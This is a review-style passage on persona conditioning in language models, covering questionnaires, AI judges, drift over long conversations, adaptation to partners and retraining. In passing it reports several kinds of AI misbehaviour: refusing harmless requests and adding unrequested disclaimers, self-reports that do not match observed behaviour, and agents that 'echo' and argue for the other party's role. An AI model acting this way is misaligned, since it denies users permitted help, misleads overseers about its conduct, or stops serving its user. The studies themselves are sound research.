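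Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong things for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 statements about habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, gave each statement 30 times to 25 models, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies. Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

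Contreras compared different models without personas, so his result does not directly test whether an assigned trait shows in dialogue. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) does not directly test this either. All 25 of its models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, and most then leaned towards impulsive advice. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Zou and colleagues that did use prompted personas and found only a weak correlation between the chatbots' self-reports and how people perceived them.

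### The case for questionnaires

Defenders of these tests cite a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which covered 18 models and more than half a million test items. According to Contreras's summary, the scores of the largest models correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established benchmarks, and prompting for a trait changed the text the models wrote in the expected direction. The change in the text is stronger evidence than the correlations because it shows an effect outside the questionnaire. Sandhan and colleagues cite the same study as a reason to trust the tests they used.

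Other researchers have designed tests for language models. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced one called TRAIT. Models refused to answer it less often than the human questionnaires, and it had higher validity and average reliability. *LMLPA* (2024) introduced another and also reported tests of its reliability and validity.

Repeating a test with different prompts and option orders addresses the objection from 2023, but not the later ones. Song, Choi and colleagues averaged over both option orders and Contreras repeated every question 30 times, but both still found a gap between scores and behaviour. Held-out questionnaires, on which FATE-5 did so well, rule out memorised answers but contain no dialogue.

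Larger models may behave more as their questionnaire scores suggest. In Han and colleagues' experiment, only the largest Qwen model had links between traits and behaviour that matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82 per cent. For now, a questionnaire can show that a model has registered a requested trait, but developers have to examine its replies to know whether they sound, for example, extraverted.

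### Decisions as well as wording

A character with a personality should also act differently from other characters. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 11 invented characters. Ten have a very high or very low score on one Big Five trait, and the eleventh is neutral on all five. A language model wrote 1,000 memories for each. The characters face the same 64 situations, and psychology experts chose and edited the response that best fits each character. The model being tested sees four responses to a situation, three of them from other characters, and must choose the one that belongs to a given character.

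The main test hides the trait profile, so a model has to infer the personality from the character's memories. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 64.9 per cent of questions correctly with the memories and 25.9 per cent without them. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Four psychology students with the same memories scored 80.8 per cent on 150 of the questions, compared with Gemini's 64.0.

Peng and colleagues also showed Gemini the full profile, which includes the trait scores and a description of the character's values and habits. With the profile alone, Gemini chose correctly 73.0 per cent of the time, and adding memories raised this to 77.7 per cent. A written profile therefore strongly affects which response a model picks, partly because the experts had used the same profile to decide the correct answers.

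The response options sometimes describe the same action. In the example Peng and colleagues print, the character files the same complaint about an injustice in the community in all four options. The correct one, for a very introverted character, is concise and has the character act alone, while in the others the character recruits allies, moralises or assigns blame. The overall score combines questions like this with ones where the characters make different choices. The model also only has to recognise a suitable response, which may be easier than writing one.

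Professional roles provide clearer evidence that personas affect more than wording. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a role, such as cardiologist. The role raised ratings of expert depth by 8 to 20 percentage points for six of the models. It also made all eight 17 to 30 points worse at following exact instructions such as "no commas". However, a job title implies knowledge and priorities that a trait score does not.

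### Asking another model to judge

In *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced DPG, GPT-4 read a character's dialogue and rated each Big Five trait from −5 to 5. Even with the best of three prompts, repeated ratings of agreeableness had a variance of 1.25, or a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

Many judges rate overall quality rather than personality. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives an example in which the persona is a partly deaf museum guide, and the other speaker has just said that their mother was very tough on them. One candidate reply sympathises, another asks what they do for a living, and the third is "i work as a hearing impaired museum tour guide." The judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 and ranks them. The third reply uses the persona's facts but ignores the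 conversation. A single score cannot show how the judge weighed the two, and it is even less informative about style.

Zhang and Traum used this procedure to re-evaluate LAPDOG, a 2023 system that adds short stories to a persona's few sentences. LAPDOG had beaten a baseline without stories on BLEU and similar measures of word overlap, but LAPDOG's code had dropped lines from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. When Zhang and Traum retrained both systems on the complete conversations, the baseline scored higher on BLEU (8.03 against 6.56). Two people and two AI judges also gave the baseline a slightly higher average rating (2.71 against 2.43), though the difference was not significant. Replies written by people averaged 3.96.

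### How well AI judges agree with people

Zhang and Traum conclude that AI judges can reliably approximate human judgement. The correlations between a human and an AI judge ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, about the same as the 0.44 between the two human judges. But the test covered only 20 conversations, so failing to find a difference between human and AI judges is weak evidence that they are equivalent. One of the two human judges was also Traum. Human and AI judges both agreed with the human ratings more closely than BLEU, which correlated with them at 0.15 or less.

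Other researchers have compared AI judges with people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), two people and GPT-5.1 scored role-playing systems on 200 queries. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), online workers chose which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an AI judge's Big Five ratings with those of one of the paper's authors on 50 items. Ji and colleagues had three people fill in the same pass-or-fail checklists as their AI judge for 100 pairs of replies.

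| Source | Measure | Human and AI judge | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Facts to Insights* | Correlation | 0.82 and 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Ji and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Zhang and Traum | Correlation | 0.29 to 0.54 | 0.44 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | Same choice | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| *Persistent Personas?* | Same Big Five rating | 62% | – |

AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and that agreement is sometimes poor. In the satisfaction test, people called 22 per cent of the pairs a tie, while the two AI judges did so for 0.6 and 7.4 per cent. When the two judges agreed and neither they nor the people called a tie, people made the same choice as the judges 83.2 per cent of the time. In *Persistent Personas?*, 88 per cent of the AI judge's ratings were within one point of the author's.

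*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI judges can identify who is speaking. Each question gives a line of dialogue from a novel, a script or a video, the line before it and descriptions of several possible speakers. People chose the right speaker 90.8 per cent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 68.8 per cent of the time. The test includes only questions on which another model was unsure of the answer, which made it harder for models in particular. Newer models may do better.

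Agreement among AI judges can also be misleading. Contreras's judges and human raters agreed moderately about how models behave (average correlation 0.51). But on how responsive and helpful the models were, the judges' ratings correlated more strongly with the models' self-reports (0.53) than the human ratings did (0.18). The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and came from one of several comparisons. If it is real, a researcher who checked a questionnaire against AI judges would wrongly conclude that it worked. Adding more judges would not help if they share the same bias. The sitcom experiment had a similar problem, because the older personality recogniser both labelled the training data and scored the results.

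Ji and colleagues' checklists come closest to testing whether AI judges can assess style. The judge agreed well with people on whether a reply showed the character's perspective, experience and values (kappa 0.77 to 0.83). It agreed less on whether the tone and vocabulary suited the role (0.36 to 0.54) and whether the style stayed the same throughout a conversation (0.06 to 0.51, depending on the annotator). Part of the reason may be that most replies passed the style checks, which tends to lower kappa.

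An AI judge is more useful for checking whether a character's outlook comes across than for checking its manner of speaking. It may rate a reply as more extraverted because the reply mentions a party. Its ratings would be better evidence about style if the texts all reported the same facts, as Oraby and colleagues' restaurant descriptions do, because the judge would have less content to go on.

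## What happens when the conversation partner, role or topic changes

Most people, like Ross in *Friends*, change their tone depending on whom they are talking to. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) compiled psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users, each in several contexts, and found that 74 per cent of the variation was between contexts for the same person and only 26 per cent between people. Two profiles of one person from different contexts would therefore correlate at only about 0.26. Measurement error counts as variation within a person, so people probably vary less between contexts than these figures suggest, but a character that never changed would still be unrealistic.

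A test of persona conditioning has to separate realistic changes from failures. Facts such as a home town should stay the same whoever asks. A trait can show more strongly in one situation than in another, because it describes how somebody tends to behave across many situations. An extravert may be quiet at a funeral, but should still talk more there than an introvert would. A speaker's style can move towards the partner's, as long as the speaker stays recognisable.

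### A vector for each pair of speakers

Li and colleagues built this kind of adaptation into a network, the Speaker-Addressee Model. It looks up the vector of the speaker, $v_i$, and the vector of the person addressed, $v_j$, and combines them:

$$V_{i,j} = \tanh(W_1 v_i + W_2 v_j)$$

The decoder then receives $V_{i,j}$ at every word, instead of $v_i$ alone as in the Speaker Model. All pairs of speakers share the learned weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Because $W_1$ and $W_2$ differ, Ross speaking to Rachel gets a different vector from Rachel speaking to Ross.

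The term $W_2 v_j$ for Rachel is the same whoever is talking to her, so the network can easily learn that people in general speak gently to her. Learning that Ross does and Chandler doesn't is harder, because a difference in how they adapt to her can come only from the way tanh flattens large values and from the decoder's own nonlinear steps.

The network can also generate replies between two speakers who never talk to each other in the training data. Sheldon and Monica belong to different series, but each has a vector, so the formula still works for the pair. Li and colleagues expect the reply to be sensible if somebody similar to Sheldon has talked to somebody similar to Monica in that data. The network learns from only 13 main characters, so close matches must be rare.

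The model could be tested only on the sitcom scripts, because the Twitter data included the author of each reply but not the person it was addressed to.

| Measure | No speaker vector | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| BLEU | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| BLEU, with reranking | 1.70% | 1.90% | 1.88% |

Adding the person addressed lowered perplexity by only another 0.4 points. BLEU hardly changed, and was slightly worse with reranking. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models and suspect that the scripts were too small to show how particular pairs interact. This is plausible. The 13 characters make 72 combinations of speaker and listener within their own series, so the scripts give fewer than 1,000 lines per combination on average, even if the main characters spoke only to each other. The network also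 reads the message it is answering, which may already reveal a lot about the person who wrote it.

The sample replies change with the listener. Asked "Do you love me?", the model's Penny answered "Of course, I love you, Leonard" to Leonard and "Of course, I love you, Emily" to Emily. Chandler told Monica that he wanted to marry her but told Rachel and Ross only that he loved them. The replies differ in facts, such as the listener's name and relationship to the speaker, but hardly in manner of speaking. Sheldon gave Emily the same answer as Penny did, though he is a much less sentimental character.

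### Harry, Sally and Superman

Large language models don't need a vector for the partner, because a prompt can describe both people. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) tested whether a character is still recognisable when the partner or the topic is unfamiliar. The study used film characters from PRODIGy, a dataset of film dialogues with speaker biographies, and 100 invented ordinary people with biographies written by GPT-4o mini. It paired film characters with others from the same film (Harry and Sally), with characters from different films (Harry and Superman) and with ordinary people, and it also paired ordinary people with each other. Some pairs discussed a topic from the target character's own dialogues, and others discussed a new topic, such as war for Harry.

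Llama 3.1 8B wrote 4,375 dialogues of eight turns each. Its prompt contained the topic, the conversation so far and five sentences from each speaker's biography. One version of the model used only this prompt, and another was also fine-tuned on 80 per cent of the film dialogues.

To measure recognition, Occhipinti and colleagues showed an evaluator a dialogue and three biographies and asked which one belonged to the target speaker. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They made the task hard by using the two wrong biographies that were most similar in meaning to the right one. The main evaluator was another copy of Llama, which they had trained for the task on film dialogues. They also varied whether the evaluator saw the partner's biography, the partner's lines, both or neither.

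| What the evaluator saw of the partner | AI judge, real film dialogue | AI judge, fine-tuned model | AI judge, prompt only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and lines | 0.820 | 0.594 | 0.755 | 0.509 |
| Biography only | 0.805 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.449 |
| Lines only | 0.588 | 0.517 | 0.742 | 0.474 |
| Neither | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.735 | 0.351 |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Occhipinti and colleagues reason that if hiding the partner makes the target harder to identify, the model must have adapted the target's lines to that partner. For example, a young woman who loves cinema might not mention films to her small daughter, so a reader would need to know about the daughter to make sense of the woman's lines.

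But the judge could match a character's biography to the partner's without learning much from the dialogue, because biographies of two characters from one film may mention the same people and events. The detailed results for the fine-tuned model partly support this explanation.

| Whom the judge had to identify | Topic | Sees only that speaker's lines | Also sees partner's biography and lines |
|---|---|---|---|
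| Film characters, same film | familiar | 0.587 | 0.830 |
| Film characters, same film | new | 0.570 | 0.807 |
| Film characters, different films | familiar | 0.565 | 0.558 |
| Film characters, different films | new | 0.572 | 0.560 |
| Film character talking to an ordinary person | familiar | 0.565 | 0.552 |
| Film character talking to an ordinary person | new | 0.574 | 0.530 |
| Ordinary person talking to a film character | familiar | 0.306 | 0.262 |
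| Ordinary person talking to a film character | new | 0.346 | 0.280 |
| Two ordinary people | new | 0.415 | 0.591 |

Information about the partner helped a great deal when both characters came from the same film and not at all when they came from different films. It also helped when the speakers were two ordinary people rather than film characters, so a shared story can't be the whole explanation.

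Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the model copes with new topics but struggles with unfamiliar partners. Their averages for familiar and new topics are almost the same, at 0.566 and 0.561. For partners, they report 0.703 for familiar pairs and 0.496 for unfamiliar ones, but their table suggests a different explanation for that drop. When the judge saw only a film character's own lines, it was right between 56 and 59 per cent of the time whoever the partner was, so Harry's lines were apparently as recognisable with Superman as with Sally. The drop comes from the loss of the helpful biography and from the difficulty of identifying ordinary people. The judge was trained on film characters, and when ordinary people were talking to film characters, it could not identify them much better than by guessing.

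The model without fine-tuning produced characters that were easier to recognise because it copied from their biographies. Rare words from the biographies appeared in its dialogues at a rate of 40.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 5.8 per cent for real film dialogues. In one dialogue between a petroleum engineer and a glider pilot, it repeated the exact terms of their biographies. The fine-tuned model instead had the engineer help the pilot with a faulty engine, which shows the engineer's liking for joint problem-solving through behaviour and is closer to personality than a repeated job title. The higher recognition score therefore reflects stated facts. Fine-tuning made the characters more natural but harder to identify because they repeated fewer of those facts.

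Human evaluators made 360 judgements on real and fine-tuned dialogues, three per dialogue. When they saw only the target's lines, they scored 0.351, which is close to chance. They did better with familiar pairs (0.497) than with unfamiliar ones (0.373). In interviews, they said they could not tell generated dialogues from real ones, several biographies often fitted, and a small detail usually decided their choice. Each level of disclosure had only about 90 judgements, so the differences between the middle conditions mean little. The task required both the evaluators and the judge to match lines to a biography, so it did not test whether they could recognise a way of speaking.

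### When the prompt also sets a role and a style

A chatbot usually has a role as well as a personality, and its instructions may also ask for a particular tone. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) varied all three at once. The prompt either gave GPT-5.2 a high level of one Big Five trait, using adjectives such as "anxious" and "touchy", or specified no trait. It also made the model a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. For tone, it asked for expressions "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible", or gave no instruction. For each of the 54 combinations, the model held 20 ten-turn dialogues with a second AI agent in English and another 20 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each Big Five trait in the first agent's lines from 1 to 5.

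The table gives the effect sizes for English as omega squared (ω²), which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings each factor explains. A value of 0.40 means about 40 per cent. Random variation and interactions between the factors account for what the individual factors don't explain.

| Rated trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
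| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Only neuroticism followed the trait prompt almost regardless of everything else. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the instruction to be emotional or rational had far more effect than the instruction to have the trait. Emotional wording made the speaker seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable, and rational wording made the speaker seem more conscientious but less extraverted and open. These shifts occurred even when the prompt named no trait. A developer who asks for a rational tone therefore also changes the personality that a reader infers.

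The trait prompt's influence on openness depended on the setting. Among chat partners, it explained 73 per cent of the variation in openness ratings, and style explained only about 5 per cent. When Nagao and colleagues left style unspecified and varied the role instead, role explained 42 per cent and the trait prompt 25 per cent. Someone selling a microwave oven has little chance to show imagination, whatever the prompt. The salesperson role made most of the assigned personalities look alike, and only the neurotic salesperson was clearly different.

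Neuroticism may have dominated because the model is so calm by default. Asking for an anxious character produces behaviour that otherwise hardly appears, and every neurotic chat partner got the maximum rating in all three styles. A model that is already kind and reliable has little room to become more so, and Feng and colleagues found the same limit when they steered a model towards dependability. Nagao and colleagues never asked for a low level of any trait. Asking for a rude or careless character might have had a much larger effect on agreeableness or conscientiousness than the table shows.

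The ratings are also less certain for some traits than others. When OpenAI's o3-mini rated the same dialogues, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. No people rated the dialogues, which matters most for neuroticism because Yamamoto and Komatani's readers could barely detect that trait in GPT-4's dialogues. Results in Japanese were broadly similar. The main exceptions were emotional chat partners, who seemed more neurotic in English, and rational but neurotic salespeople, who stayed calmer in Japanese.

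A task can also hide a trait. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), a classifier labelled 97.5 per cent of an extravert agent's utterances as extraverted in an ice-breaking conversation. During a negotiation, it labelled 68 per cent of utterances as extraverted for both the extravert agent and an introvert agent. The extravert still gave longer answers than the introvert in both tasks, so some difference in style remained during the negotiation, though the classifier missed it.

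### Fading over a long conversation

A character can change while the partner, role and topic all stay the same. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) followed characters with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) through 18-turn conversations. ADHD is not a Big Five trait, but it has well-defined signs, such as losing track of the conversation or interrupting, and an established rating scale with separate forms for the person and an observer.

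Seven models played the characters. The partner, another AI agent, asked simple questions and gave no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in the 12-item self-report form, and three AI raters that had not seen the prompt filled in the observer form for everything the character had said so far. Scores run from 0 to 36.

| Character | Self-report: turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 | Observers: turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
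|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Weak symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No character assigned | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The models' self-reports stayed the same, while the visible symptoms of the stronger characters faded. A questionnaire at the end of the conversation would therefore have suggested that the characters were stable. Models with no assigned character also reported moderate symptoms that observers could hardly see. A model can use its prompt when it fills in the questionnaire, but an observer sees only the conversation.

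The models differed considerably in how fast the character faded. These are the results for strong symptoms.

| Model | Self-report, turns 6 / 12 / 18 | Observers, turns 6 / 12 / 18 | Observers, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.4 / 29.6 / 29.8 | 19.7 / 19.4 / 18.4 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6 / 28.5 / 28.6 | 20.3 / 19.9 / 18.7 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.6 / 31.4 / 31.2 | 15.0 / 13.9 / 11.9 | −3.1 |
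| Grok 4.1 | 30.3 / 29.8 / 29.8 | 15.9 / 12.9 / 12.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 27.4 / 27.7 / 27.9 | 17.1 / 13.7 / 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6 / 25.3 / 25.5 | 16.6 / 14.3 / 11.8 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.7 / 26.2 / 25.9 | 17.5 / 13.5 / 12.0 | −5.5 |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues call Claude the steadiest model for strong symptoms, but in their figures Gemini's character faded slightly less. With moderate symptoms, Gemini's character became slightly more pronounced (+0.3), while GPT-5.1's again faded most (−4.7). Strong symptoms faded by 2.7 points when the prompt described them with numbers, such as "Inattention (6/7)", and by 4.0 when it described them in prose.

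Some of the decline may have causes other than a loss of character. A conversation can move to subjects that give fewer chances to show symptoms, and a partner who only asks polite questions gives the character little to react to. Raters may also judge long texts differently from short ones. Their agreement with each other fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18 (1 would be perfect). However, rating everything said so far could also hide some of the decline. If the raters in effect averaged over the whole text, scores of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would put the last six turns alone at only about 11.4.

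The AI raters seem sound, at least for short texts. Five psychologists rated 20 of the models' accounts of a working day, and their average ratings agreed very closely with the AI average (0.95). But these accounts were standalone texts from a separate experiment, not conversations.

### When two models talk to each other

*Stable Personas* used a neutral partner that was meant to have no influence, but most partners have some, and language models tend to pick up the language they read. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured how well model replies matched the preceding conversation in their use of word categories such as pronouns and conjunctions. The replies matched it better than randomly chosen utterances did in 44 of 48 comparisons. Models trained only to predict text generally adapted more than those also trained to follow instructions.

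In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) looked at sentence structure. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different "language personas" and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They listed the grammatical rules each agent used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether its partner had used them in the first half. For comparison, they checked the same rules against the first half of an unrelated conversation.

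An agent was more likely to use a structure if its own partner had used it than if a speaker in an unrelated conversation had. The effect in the regression model was 0.198, which means that the odds were about 22 per cent higher. In recorded telephone calls between people, the effect was 0.228, or about 26 per cent. The 17 agents were copies of one model, so they could also have grown alike by reverting to GPT-4o's usual style, but then they would have resembled strangers as much as their partners, which they did not.

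In a second experiment, two of the agents held 506 usable conversations, and the difference between their sentence structures shrank steadily, most near the beginning. This experiment had no unrelated conversations for comparison, so some of the shrinkage may be a return to the default style. The agents converged about as much as people do, which is hardly a fault in itself, but it is a problem when the developer wants a character to keep its style. If a terse character talks to a chatty one, both will probably end up somewhere in between.

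Chatbots don't adapt equally to all partners. The dialogue systems in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* mainly copied users' obvious emotion and energy, and rarely adjusted to quiet or reserved users. A chatbot could therefore adapt more to a partner with a lively persona than to one with a shy persona.

A character can adapt to a partner's syntax without changing personality. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested personality by having two models debate topics such as nuclear energy. Each model was assigned a high or low level of every Big Five trait and told not to mention the traits. GPT-4o debated with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and an older 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Bhandari and colleagues then counted words linked to each trait to see whether the text matched the assigned level.

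For agreeableness, GPT-4o's text matched its assigned level in 68 and 65 per cent of cases with the first two partners but 52 per cent with DeepSeek, which is about chance level. Bhandari and colleagues compare this with the way people's personality varies with company. The drop may also have occurred because DeepSeek often failed to follow its instructions and wrote turns of erratic length, so GPT-4o was answering a partner that kept breaking the format of the debate. A person might also be less agreeable in that situation, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of partners with different personalities.

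Their AI judges also tried to infer the assigned traits, but agreed poorly even on extraversion, usually the easiest trait for human readers to judge (Fleiss' kappa between 0.10 and 0.29). Turns of under 50 words on a set topic probably give little chance to show sociability, much as the negotiation did for the virtual agents.

A more serious failure is for an agent to drop its assigned role and mirror its partner, as if a customer's agent began to talk like the seller. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Echoing*, using more than 2,500 conversations in four domains, three of them commercial. Echoing rates reached 70 per cent for some combinations of model and domain. Advanced reasoning models still echoed in 32.8 per cent of cases, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce the rate. The failure appeared as conversations grew longer, from about seven turns per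 agent.

Such rates depend on the counting rule. *SPASM* (2026), which studies the same failure, counts a whole conversation as echoing if one message sounds more like the partner's role than the speaker's own. A rate of 70 per cent under that rule could include many conversations with a single slip. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that people normally keep a conversation on course, and that nobody does this when two agents talk to each other. Mirroring is harmful here in a way that it isn't in small talk, because an agent that argues for the other side has stopped serving its user.

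Older models also drifted from their instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Kenneth Li's team, who found significant drift within eight rounds when two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Frisch and Giulianelli, in which GPT-3.5 agents with different personality profiles differed in how consistent they were and in how far they adopted their partner's language. Baltaji and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that telling agents to debate made their personas less stable. Such instructions may have added to the instability in Bhandari's debates.

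The topic of a conversation also affects the assistant character that companies train into their models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations in conversations with a simulated user and measured how far they moved from the range typical of that character. The activations stayed within that range when the subject was coding or writing, and moved furthest from it in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy. The default assistant can therefore fade during a conversation, as the assigned characters did in *Stable Personas*, though those possibly faded towards the default assistant.

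### Reminders and corrections

The obvious remedy for persona drift is to remind the model of its persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who told a friend about their school day. Four AI judges rated each block of four turns separately, which kept them from averaging over a growing text, and the characters still drifted.

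A general reminder was a fixed two-sentence message telling the model to remember its persona, while a full reinjection repeated the entire character description. Leins and colleagues sent each kind either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or only when the ratings showed that the character had drifted. In the most elaborate method, a separate monitor model received the character description, the last four turns and a table showing which symptoms had become too weak or too strong, and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences. Each message was included in the character model's input for one reply only, and the partner never received it.

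| Method | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| General reminder | 22–27% |
| Full character description again | 35–38% |
| Specific correction written by a monitor | 87% |

No method stopped the drift entirely. Repeating the description only after signs of drift appeared worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule, so developers who only want to repeat the description don't need to monitor for drift.

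A separate measure, or human readers, might find a smaller gain than 87 per cent. The monitor's table came from the same judges and the same 18 symptoms that Leins and colleagues used to score the result, so the model was in effect told which items to improve before the next test. The target for each symptom was also the character's own score in the first four turns, not the level that the prompt had requested, so a character that started out too mild would stay too mild and still count as a success. Leins and colleagues say that they need to test the parts of the method separately.

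Other remedies change the training or the format of the messages. Abdulhai and colleagues, cited by Leins and colleagues, rewarded models for staying consistent over many turns and cut inconsistency by more than 55 per cent, but this requires access to the model's weights. Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents give structured responses at chosen points, which reduced echoing to 9 per cent. A fixed format suits a hotel booking, where an agent mainly has to remember which side it is on. It would preserve a style poorly, because it would replace much of the character's wording.

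## What survives retraining, fine-tuning or a new base model

How much of a persona survives a change to the model depends on how the conditioning method stores it. Developers may retrain the same design from a new random start, add a speaker, fine-tune the model on other data, or switch to a different base model, the pretrained network underneath a chatbot. A text prompt stores the persona in words, which any language model can process. Speaker embeddings, soft prompts, adapters (small learned additions to a model's weights) and activation vectors store it in numbers that work only with particular weights. Trait scores are numbers that people can interpret, but a learned mapping has to turn them into wording.

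The table shows what a developer has to do in each case. Most entries are inferences from how the methods work, because researchers have tested only a few of them.

| Method | New random start | New speaker | Fine-tuning on other data | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding | Learn all vectors again | Learn one vector | Keep the vectors, check the effect | Learn all vectors again |
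| Trait scores | Keep the scores, relearn the mapping | Enter new scores | Keep both, check the effect | Keep the scores, relearn the mapping |
| Text prompt | Keep the text, check the effect | Write new text | Keep the text, check the effect | Keep the text, check the effect |
| Soft prompt or adapter | Train again | Enter new scores if a network computes it from them, otherwise train a new one | Keep it, check the effect | Train again |
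| Activation vector | Extract again | Extract from new examples | Usually still works | Extract again or translate |

### Why a speaker vector means nothing in another network

Suppose a tiny network gives each speaker two numbers and adds three times the first number to the score of the word "cheers". Training gives a British user the vector (1, 0), which raises that score by 3. From a different random start, the network might have used the second number instead and given the same user the vector (0, 1). Both networks make the user sound equally British, but the vector (1, 0) from the first network adds nothing to the score of "cheers" in the second.

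In full-sized networks too, many different sets of speaker vectors give exactly the same predictions if the weights match them. Which set the network learns therefore depends largely on its random starting values, not on the training data. Two speakers whose vectors are close together in one network are probably also close in a retrained one, because they write alike, but there seems to be no published test of this for the Speaker Model.

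Trait scores keep their human meaning across networks, so an extraversion score of 6.5 out of 7 always describes a very outgoing person. But in Xing and Fernández's trait network, the matrix that translates the scores starts as random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, and a second training run would produce a different matrix. The second run might also link the trait to different words. If the more extraverted sitcom characters used more exclamation marks and also talked more about dating, one run could link extraversion mainly to the punctuation and another to the subject.

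### The early studies did not repeat their training

Training the same network several times would show how much its personality depends on the random start. Xing and Fernández's ten repetitions covered only the sampling and classification, so they all used the same trained networks. In the score from repetition $k$,

$$F_k = \mu + a + e_k$$

$\mu$ is the average score that networks of this design would get, $a$ is the random variation from the single training run, and $e_k$ is the random variation from sampling. Averaging ten repetitions reduces the effect of $e_k$ but leaves $a$ unchanged. The significance tests therefore show that these particular networks differ in how distinguishable their characters are, but not that retrained networks would differ in the same way.

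Li and colleagues (2016) and Herzig and colleagues (2017) also report one result per network. Li's main network took about a month to train, so repeating the run would have been slow. The closest thing to a repeated run is Xing's reconstruction of the Speaker Model, which improved perplexity less than the original but also used less pretraining data.

Few studies repeat fine-tuning with different random seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases, attributes this to the expense of fine-tuning large models. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained each version of its personality models once, and each run took 14 to 32 hours.

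Studies of other behaviour suggest that the variation can be large or small. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same fine-tuning, depending only on the random seed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports five fine-tuning runs that behaved very similarly, even though each run also drew a different sample of documents. Neither experiment measured personality, so the size of $a$ for a persona remains unknown.

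### Adding a speaker after training

A developer can add a speaker to a trained network without affecting the others by freezing the shared weights and learning only the new speaker's vector. Cho and Cheong did this with a large language model. The training text can even be ordinary posts, as in Luan and colleagues' work. If the shared weights also change, every existing speaker's replies may change.

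A frozen network can express only the kinds of variation it learned in training. Most new speakers probably resemble someone in a training set of 74,003 Twitter users, but not anyone in a set of 13 sitcom characters. A model conditioned on trait scores needs no training for a new speaker, but someone or something has to supply the scores.

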